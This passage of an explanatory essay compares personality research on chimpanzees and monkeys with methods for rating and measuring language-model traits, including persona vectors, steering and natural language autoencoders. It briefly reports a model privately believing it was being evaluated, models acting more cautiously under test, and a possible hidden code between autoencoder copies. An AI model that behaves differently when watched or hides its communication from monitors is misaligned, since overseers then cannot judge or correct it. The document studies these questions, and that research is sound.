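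Altschul and colleagues used two methods to limit the problem. They first used a *survival tree*, which searches all the variables for the split that best separates animals with different survival. The tree split the males at a level of agreeableness just below average (*p* < .027) and made no other split by personality. This result is somewhat reassuring because such trees usually correct for the number of variables they search. They also averaged many versions of the analysis, giving more weight to those that fitted the data better. Averaging prevents researchers from choosing whichever version gives the best result, but it does not reduce the number of traits.

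The choice of analysis clearly mattered. An earlier report on almost 600 chimpanzees, *Longevity and personality in captive chimpanzees (Pan troglodytes)* (Altschul, King and colleagues, 2016), found that extraversion had the strongest link with survival, followed by agreeableness and dominance. Extraversion and agreeableness were related to survival in opposite directions. Of the three traits, only agreeableness was also significant in the 2018 report, which makes its link with survival the most credible.

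The predictions are also less impressive than they look. In the published peer reviews of Altschul and colleagues' 2018 paper, reviewers objected that the hypotheses had come after the results. The researchers responded by rewriting the introduction around a theory about how animals divide their energy between reproduction and staying healthy. In the thesis, Altschul had expected less neurotic chimpanzees to live longer if chimpanzees resembled people, and more dominant ones to live longer if chimpanzees resembled other primates. In the published paper, the researchers predicted the opposite for both traits. The prediction for agreeableness, the one the data supported, stayed the same.

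### When a reputation changes the outcome

The reviewers also objected that keepers talk about their animals and so influence one another's ratings. Showing that ratings predict later outcomes partly answers this objection. Ratings based on false gossip should not predict when a chimpanzee will die, though they might if the gossip affects how staff treat the animal.

Suppose keepers wrongly think a male chimpanzee is aggressive. They may house him alone, spend less time near him and notice an infection later. If he then dies young, the rating will have predicted his death even though it described his behavior incorrectly. An accurate rating could also predict survival through differences in care, since a male that lets a vet examine him is easier to treat. In that case, agreeableness would help chimpanzees live longer in zoos but perhaps not in the wild.

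The chimpanzee analysis allowed for differences in survival between groups in the sample, such as animals from different countries. It could not show whether staff at any given zoo treated agreeable males better than the other males there. Researchers could test this by comparing how often each animal saw a vet, how early staff discovered its illnesses and how long it lived alone.

Wild animals do not depend on keepers, but their ratings can still be made after the outcome is known. *Personality traits, rank attainment, and siring success* compared ratings of male chimpanzees at Gombe with 37 years of records of their rank and offspring. Field assistants made many of these ratings from memory, when they already knew which males had reached high rank. A link between a trait and rank in such data may be real, but it is not a prediction in the sense used here.

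### An equivalent test for language models

For a language model, the later tasks should be ones the raters have not seen, and something relevant should have changed since they gave their ratings. Waiting a few months does not make the test harder, because the model's weights stay fixed.

| What changes after the rating | Later outcome | What a match would show |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The tasks | How often the model abandons a correct answer in newly written tasks | The rating describes more than the conversations the raters read |
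| The users | How often it does so in real conversations after release | The rating also applies outside the laboratory |
| The weights | How often it does so after further training | The difference between models survives training |

In a full test, several people would read conversations with many unreleased models, not knowing which models they were, and rate each one on traits such as deference. The researcher would save the ratings and a list of the acts that count toward each trait. After the models were released or trained further, other people who had not seen the ratings would count those acts, and the researcher would check whether models rated higher on a trait performed more of the acts listed for it. If the forecasts were based on the models' internal activity, the test would evaluate that measurement instead of the ratings.

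None of the following studies meets this standard, although each comes close in some way. Kocielnik and colleagues tested behavior in a separate conversation, but the models described themselves and their weights had not changed. Contreras used outside raters, but they had read some of the replies used as the outcome. Huang and Hadfi compared observers' ratings with the personas' instructions, but the instructions came before the ratings, so they are not a later outcome.

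Zierahn and colleagues came closer to testing the effect of training because they compared models before and after it. They found that average questionnaire scores shifted, but this does not show whether the models that seemed most agreeable before training also behaved most agreeably afterwards.

A test after release would face some of the same problems as the survival studies. A company that learns that raters find its chatbot too deferential may retrain it, much as keepers may treat an ape differently because of its reputation. Researchers should therefore keep the ratings secret until they have recorded the outcome. A model's withdrawal date is a poor equivalent of an animal's date of death, because the company may withdraw the model in response to complaints about its personality.

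Users also choose their chatbots. If they take medical questions to one model and programming questions to another, the first will probably give more warnings even if the two are equally cautious. The researcher could collect real requests after release and give the same sample to every model. Comparing models of similar size from the same company would also help, since a rater who recognizes the company's style might predict a model's behavior from its reputation.

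Even an accurate rating may add little to a count of earlier behavior. Suppose ratings of deference correlate .50 with how often models later abandon correct answers. Earlier counts of the same behavior correlate .60 with the later counts and .70 with the ratings. Holding the earlier counts constant reduces the correlation between the ratings and later behavior to about .14, by the partial correlation formula used in the study of dogs and their owners. The raters would have judged the models fairly well, but a developer who already had the earlier counts would gain little from the ratings.

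Researchers who have saved old weights do not need to wait years for the outcome. They can have raters judge an early version of each model and then test the next version, provided that the raters know nothing about the later one. A judge model may have been trained on reviews of the later version, unless its training data ends before that version's release.

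## Do ratings correspond to anything measurable inside the subject?

Ratings of chimpanzees and monkeys are related to brain structure, hormones and genes, but the links tend to be weak or uncertain, and some change direction between studies. In 191 chimpanzees, hippocampus size explained only about 2 percent of the variation in rated impulsivity. In language models, researchers can find a pattern of internal activity that accompanies a trait, strengthen or weaken that pattern, and see how behavior changes. This can show that the pattern affects behavior, but not that people's ratings of unaltered models depend on it.

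### What an internal measurement adds

If keepers' ratings of chimpanzees correlate with measurements of the animals' brains, the ratings probably contain some information about the animals. A keeper who rates a chimpanzee as impulsive has never seen its brain. The keeper also cannot learn from gossip, or from the meaning of the word "impulsive", which chimpanzees have a large hippocampus, a brain structure involved in memory and the control of behavior.

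However, that information may be something obvious, such as the animal's sex, age or size. These may all be related to its brain, so researchers need to control for them.

An internal correlate also does not show that the keepers used the right word. A brain region linked to ratings of "dominance" might instead be related to fearlessness or physical strength. The *jingle fallacy* is the assumption that two traits are the same because they share a label. *Whither dominance?* applies this warning to comparisons between species. Male chimpanzees and orangutans get higher dominance ratings than females, but among bonobos, females hold the higher ranks and get higher assertiveness ratings than males.

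A correlate also does not show that two traits are separate. Suppose a measure of a brain region in chimpanzees correlates .20 with rated boldness and is unrelated to actual sociability, but a halo effect makes the boldness and sociability ratings correlate .75. If the brain measure is related to sociability ratings only through this overlap, it will correlate .20 × .75, or .15, with them. A researcher who collected only sociability ratings could wrongly conclude that the region makes chimpanzees sociable.

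### Chimpanzee brains

Researchers usually scan captive chimpanzees under anesthesia during a yearly health check. They measure *gray matter*, the tissue that contains most of the brain's nerve cell bodies, and compare it with staff ratings of personality.

| Chimpanzees | Measurement | Rated traits linked to it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 74 | Subgenual cingulate cortex, a small area near the front of the brain | Dominance and conscientiousness, in males |
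| 107 | Gray matter in the frontal cortex | Extraversion and dominance |
| 191 | Amygdala | None |
| 191 | Hippocampus | Impulsivity and two broader traits that overlap with it |
| 155 | Gray matter throughout the brain | Extraversion |

Blatchley and Hopkins published the first result in 2010, and Robert Latzman's team published the second in 2015. Both linked dominance to an area near the front of the brain, which is some support for the connection, but the first study found it only in males and the second covered a larger area. Significant effects in small samples also tend to be overestimates. To be significant, a correlation has to reach about .23 with 74 animals, .19 with 107, and .36 in a subgroup of 30 males. If the true correlation were .10, any significant result in the expected direction would therefore be about two to four times too large.

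In the study of 191 chimpanzees, researchers traced the hippocampus and the amygdala, which is involved in fear and other emotions, on the brain scans. They divided the volume of each structure by the volume of the brain hemisphere so that large-brained animals would not automatically score higher. Because the images came from two types of scanner, they also standardized the measurements within each type. Each animal was scanned within two years of being rated.

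They expected the amygdala to be related to positive and negative emotionality, but it was not significantly related to any trait. This is weak evidence that no link exists, because amygdala volume correlates only about .10 with neuroticism even in very large human samples. A study of 191 animals would have a 28 percent chance of detecting a correlation that small, and an 80 percent chance would require about 780 animals.

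Chimpanzees with a larger hippocampus were rated slightly more impulsive (standardized coefficient .15, 95 percent confidence interval about .01 to .29). If both measures are roughly normally distributed, someone who knew only whether a chimpanzee's hippocampus was larger or smaller than average could correctly guess whether its impulsivity rating was above or below average about 55 percent of the time.

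Even this link could be due to chance. The researchers grouped the ratings into two, three, four and five traits, which gave 14 traits and 28 possible links with the two structures. Three links were significant at the 5 percent level, and chance would produce one or two. All three involved the hippocampus and poor self-control, so they are closer to one finding at three levels of detail than to three separate findings. None would remain significant after a strict correction for 28 tests.

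Experiments on monkeys also make the direction of the link harder to explain. Machado and Bachevalier reported in 2006 that rhesus macaques with hippocampal damage were more excitable and explored more. If losing part of the hippocampus reduces restraint, we might expect impulsive chimpanzees to have a smaller hippocampus. But a larger hippocampus does not necessarily work better, and damage differs from natural variation in size.

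### Searching the whole brain

*Characterizing the personality and gray matter volume of chimpanzees* (Hopkins, Mulholland and Latzman, 2023) searched the whole brain instead of choosing structures in advance. It focused on extraversion and *receptive joint attention*, the ability to follow another individual's gaze or pointing. In one test, an experimenter pointed at one of two plastic pipes and called the chimpanzee's name. In another, the experimenter looked over the chimpanzee's shoulder as if something were behind it. If the chimpanzee did not turn around, the experimenter also pointed, and then added a vocal prompt.

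Among 189 chimpanzees, extraversion ratings correlated .37 with scores on the first test and .19 with scores on the second after the researchers controlled for age, sex and rearing. They also searched brain scans from 155 of the animals for areas where the amount of gray matter was related to both extraversion and joint attention. They found five main areas, including parts of the frontal and temporal lobes, where more gray matter went with higher scores.

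The researchers tested each point in the brain at the 1 percent level and did not correct for the number of points. Of every 100,000 points unrelated to extraversion, about 1,000 would pass by chance. Also requiring a link with joint attention would reduce this to about 10 if the two sets of results were independent. But extraversion and joint attention were correlated, so a chance link with one made a chance link with the other more likely. They also smoothed the scans, which makes neighboring points similar, so false positives can form a patch that looks like a brain region.

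Age is another possible explanation. Hopkins and colleagues controlled for sex, scanner and rearing history in the brain analysis, but they do not list age among the controls. In the study of 191 chimpanzees, which drew on the same two colonies, older animals got lower extraversion ratings. If older animals also had less gray matter, age alone would make extraversion ratings and gray matter correlate. Controlling for rearing removes some of this effect, because most of the oldest chimpanzees had been born in the wild.

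Human studies with larger samples have not found consistent links between personality and brain structure either. *Widespread associations between trait conscientiousness and thickness of brain cortical regions* reviews several, including one of 116 people in which more neurotic people had more gray matter in part of the left temporal lobe, and one of 507 in which they had less in a similar area. *Where am I?* describes a study in which self-described extraverts had thinner gray matter in the right lower prefrontal cortex. Hopkins and colleagues found a greater volume of gray matter in a similar part of the brain in extraverted chimpanzees, although volume and thickness are different measures.

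Even a replicated link between the brain and personality ratings would not show which causes the other. An extraverted chimpanzee spends more time with others, and this experience may change its brain. Early life could also affect both the brain and personality. In the study by Hopkins and colleagues, chimpanzees raised by people in a nursery were rated lower in agreeableness and higher in extraversion than those raised by their mothers.

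### Hormones and immunity in monkeys

The body releases the hormone cortisol in response to stress and in a daily cycle. A blood sample shows its level at one moment, when the monkey may be stressed by the needle. Hair takes up cortisol as it grows, so a hair sample reflects an average over weeks or months, which is closer to what a personality rating is supposed to describe.

*Common marmoset (Callithrix jacchus) personality, subjective well-being, hair cortisol level* used factor analysis to group ratings of marmosets, which are small South American monkeys, into dominance, sociability and neuroticism. The researchers then compared the monkeys' scores with the cortisol in their hair. More sociable marmosets had more cortisol but were also rated higher in well-being, so the extra cortisol does not seem to mean they were miserable.

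Most of the evidence from other primates suggests the opposite. The review *A physiological profile approach to animal temperament* found that more sociable primates tend to have lower baseline levels of glucocorticoids, the group of hormones that includes cortisol. Two studies found a weaker hormonal response to stress in more sociable animals, and three found no relationship.

The studies' results may differ because hair and blood samples measure different things or because the species differ. "Sociable" may also have different meanings across the studies. The review defines sociability as how often an animal interacts with others, or how many others it interacts with. The marmoset dimension came from ratings of several traits, so it may include behavior that the other measures leave out. Hormone levels cannot show which of these should be called sociability.

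The immune findings are more consistent, but they depend on which part of the immune system researchers measure. More sociable primates tend to produce a stronger antibody response. John Capitanio and Erica Sloan concluded that these animals also have stronger cell-based defenses against particular infections, but weaker general defenses. The review found one study that contradicted this. The evidence therefore doesn't establish that sociable monkeys are healthier.

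### Families and genes

*Heritability* is the share of the differences between individuals that comes from genetic differences between them. It applies to one population in one set of conditions. Researchers estimate it in chimpanzees by testing whether closer relatives have more similar ratings. If *A* is the variance from the added effects of many genes and *V* is the total variance in ratings, then

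heritability (*h*²) = *A* / *V*

expected correlation between relatives = relatedness × *h*².

A parent and offspring have a relatedness of .50, and half-siblings have a relatedness of .25. If heritability is .40, their ratings should correlate at .20 and .10, provided that relatives resemble each other only because of shared genes. A computer program can find the heritability that best fits all the pairs in a family tree.

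Hopkins and colleagues estimated the heritability of personality ratings for 189 chimpanzees, controlling for age, sex and rearing history. Extraversion, agreeableness and dominance were significantly heritable, but intellect and impulsivity were not. Error in the ratings counts as nongenetic variance, so a trait can seem less heritable because keepers find it hard to judge. If a trait's heritability were .50 when measured perfectly and its ratings had a reliability of .60, the estimate would be about .30.

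Ratings can also make a trait look more heritable than it is. Keepers often know which animals are related, whereas they are less likely to know what an animal's brain scan shows. A keeper who thinks that a mother is bold may expect her son to be bold too. Researchers could test for this by comparing ratings from staff who know an animal's family with those from staff who do not. Another useful check would be to compare ratings of fathers and their offspring that keepers made before a genetic test revealed which male was the father.

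The same program can estimate a *genetic correlation*, which is how far the genetic effects on two traits overlap. The genetic correlation between extraversion and joint attention was .68, but the standard error was .33 and the result was not quite significant (*p* = .06). The data are compatible with anything from almost no overlap to complete overlap.

Other studies have looked at particular genes. Latzman, Hopkins and colleagues (2014), in *Personality in Chimpanzees (Pan troglodytes)*, linked a gene for a receptor of the hormone vasopressin to ratings of dominance and disinhibition, with effects that differed between males and females. Hong, Weiss and colleagues (2011), in *Polymorphism of the Tryptophan Hydroxylase 2 (TPH2) Gene*, linked neuroticism ratings to a variant of a gene that helps the brain make serotonin. The link was significant in their two samples combined, after a correction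 for six tests, but not in either sample alone.

A chimpanzee has its gene variants from conception, so its neuroticism cannot have caused them, whereas it could have affected its brain scans or hormone levels. Combining samples can reveal a weak link between a variant and neuroticism ratings, but it can also create a false one. If one group of chimpanzees has more of a variant and also has raters who give higher neuroticism scores, the variant will appear to be linked to neuroticism unless the analysis accounts for the group.

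Experience can change the chemical marks on DNA that affect how active a gene is, so these marks do not have this advantage. Hopkins and colleagues tested 51 chimpanzees in which other researchers had linked such marks on a dopamine receptor gene to extraversion. The marks also correlated .46 with scores on the second joint attention test. The measurements came from blood, where the marks may not reflect the same gene's activity in the brain.

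### Finding a trait direction in a language model

As a language model processes text, it computes long lists of numbers called *activations*. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, describes *persona vectors*, a method for finding the part of these activations that accompanies a trait. The researcher describes the trait in ordinary language, and an automated procedure then collects activations from cases where the model expresses the trait and cases where it does not.

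Suppose the trait is flattery and each case has only two activations instead of thousands.

| Case | First activation | Second activation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Flattering reply about a poem | 5 | 1 |
| Flattering reply about a budget | 3 | 3 |
| Plain reply about a poem | 2 | 1 |
| Plain reply about a budget | 0 | 3 |

The flattering replies average (4, 2) and the plain ones average (1, 2). Subtracting the second average from the first gives the persona vector, (3, 0). The second activation depends on the topic, so it cancels out. If all the flattering replies had been about poems and all the plain ones about budgets, it would not have cancelled out, and the vector would have been a mixture of flattery and poetry.

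Researchers can use the vector in two ways. For *monitoring*, they check how far the activations in a new conversation lie in the vector's direction. For *steering*, they change the activations while the model is writing:

new activations = old activations + *α* × persona vector.

A positive *α* strengthens the trait and a negative one suppresses it. With *α* = −1, the activations for the flattering reply about a poem change from (5, 1) to (2, 1), the same as for the plain reply about a poem. The weights stay the same, so the researcher can turn the effect on and off.

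Later researchers applied the method to the Big Five. They made a vector for the high end and a vector for the low end of each trait, ten in all, and found that they could combine vectors to control several traits at once. Having separate vectors also lets researchers test whether the two ends belong to a single dimension. If they do, the vector for extraversion should point in nearly the opposite direction from the vector for introversion.

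### What steering can show

Steering, unlike comparing chimpanzees' brains, is an experiment. The researcher can give the same model the same request with and without the steering vector, so differences in age, rearing or training cannot explain the result. The nearest equivalent in animals is a lesion or a drug, but a lesion is permanent and usually affects more than one kind of behavior.

A model may also behave differently because the researcher has disturbed its activations, whatever the direction. Adding a random vector of the same length is a simple check. To test whether the vector is specific to one trait, the researcher can steer several traits in turn and measure behavior related to each of them. The results might look like this:

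| Vector added | Change in compliments per reply | Change in warnings per reply |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Flattery | +3 | 0 |
| Caution | 0 | +2 |
| Random | 0 | 0 |

This is similar to Campbell and Fiske's matrix, except that the researcher changes one trait instead of comparing subjects that already differ. If the flattery vector had also added two warnings, it might have been making replies longer or more eager to help as well as more flattering.

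Starting with trait words creates another problem, because a model asked to be extraverted may use what it has learned about the word, such as that extraverts like parties. The resulting vector may then make the model talk about parties without making it more talkative or assertive. Similarity of meaning would produce a neat set of vectors for the Big Five even if the model did not normally behave in ways that fit those traits.

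A judge model might not detect this problem, because it may have learned the same associations and could give a high extraversion score to any reply that mentions a party. In a better test, people who don't know which replies were steered would count acts the researcher chose in advance, and the requests would differ from those used to make the vector.

Steering also does not explain why models differ. A drug might make any monkey more aggressive even if natural differences in aggression have nothing to do with that drug. Similarly, a vector may make a model flattering even if two companies' models differ in flattery for another reason. Comparing models is difficult because the same position in two models' lists of activations need not mean the same thing, whereas researchers can identify the hippocampus in every chimpanzee.

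### Forecasting the effects of training

Further training can change a model's personality in ways its developers did not intend. The textbook suggests that subtracting a persona vector could correct such a change. A vector would be even more useful if developers could use it to predict the change before training began.

To test whether a flattery vector predicts behavior, researchers could calculate how far each of many training datasets lies in the vector's direction, train one copy of the model on each, and then count compliments in new conversations. The predictions would be successful if the datasets with the highest scores produced the most flattering models. Measuring the activations after training would be a weaker test. It could show that a change in behavior came with a change inside the model, but by then developers could find the change in behavior by reading the model's replies.

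The forecasts should also be better than those of a person who reads the datasets. If a dataset is full of compliments, a reader can predict without a vector what the model will learn from it. A harder case would be a dataset that looks harmless but still makes the model more flattering.

*Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, December 2026) still lists anticipating how training will shape models among the needs of Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies what happens inside the company's models. After years of trying to break models into parts and explain how the parts work together, the team now concentrates on work likely to help with safety immediately or within about 18 months. One reason is that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, so people who read only a model's output may miss more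 issues. Lindsey argues that this makes it more urgent to improve, evaluate and use methods that monitor activations directly.

### Starting from the activity instead of the trait word

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that translates a language model's activations into text. It uses two copies of the model. The first turns activations into a written description, and the second tries to reconstruct them from the description alone. Training rewards the pair when the reconstruction is close to the original.

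A researcher using persona vectors has to choose a trait before looking inside the model, whereas this tool lets the researcher read a description first and perhaps find something nobody thought to look for. When the team tested Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, some descriptions indicated that the model believed it was being evaluated, although it had not said so. A model may behave more cautiously when it detects a test, and raters who read only the test conversations would then overestimate its caution, much as a keeper might misjudge a chimpanzee that behaves differently when people are near.

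The descriptions are not a direct record of what the model was doing. Training rewarded accurate reconstruction rather than truth, so the two copies could in principle use a phrase as a private code. The descriptions did become more informative during training, and the researchers checked their case studies with other methods. But the tool describes activity in human language. If it produced the description "anxious", researchers would have to ask whether that word fits, as they do when a keeper rates an ape as anxious.

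### Comparing the ratings with the activity

Steering experiments start with a trait word and end with behavior, so they can leave out the ratings whose accuracy is in question. To compare ratings with internal activity, researchers would have people rate many versions of a model that had been trained differently but still used their activations in similar ways. The researchers would then measure each version's position along a persona vector and correlate those positions with the ratings.

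The activations and ratings would have to come from different conversations. A chimpanzee's brain scan is separate from the behavior its keeper saw, but a model's activations depend on the text it is reading and writing. If raters judged a flattering reply and researchers measured activations from the same reply, that one reply could make both scores high.

The researchers could then steer the versions toward the same position along the vector and show new replies to raters who did not know what had changed. If the ratings became much more alike while ratings of other traits still differed, the activity measured by the vector would probably explain much of what the raters had noticed. If the ratings hardly changed, steering along the vector might still produce flattery, but the raters would mainly have been responding to something else.
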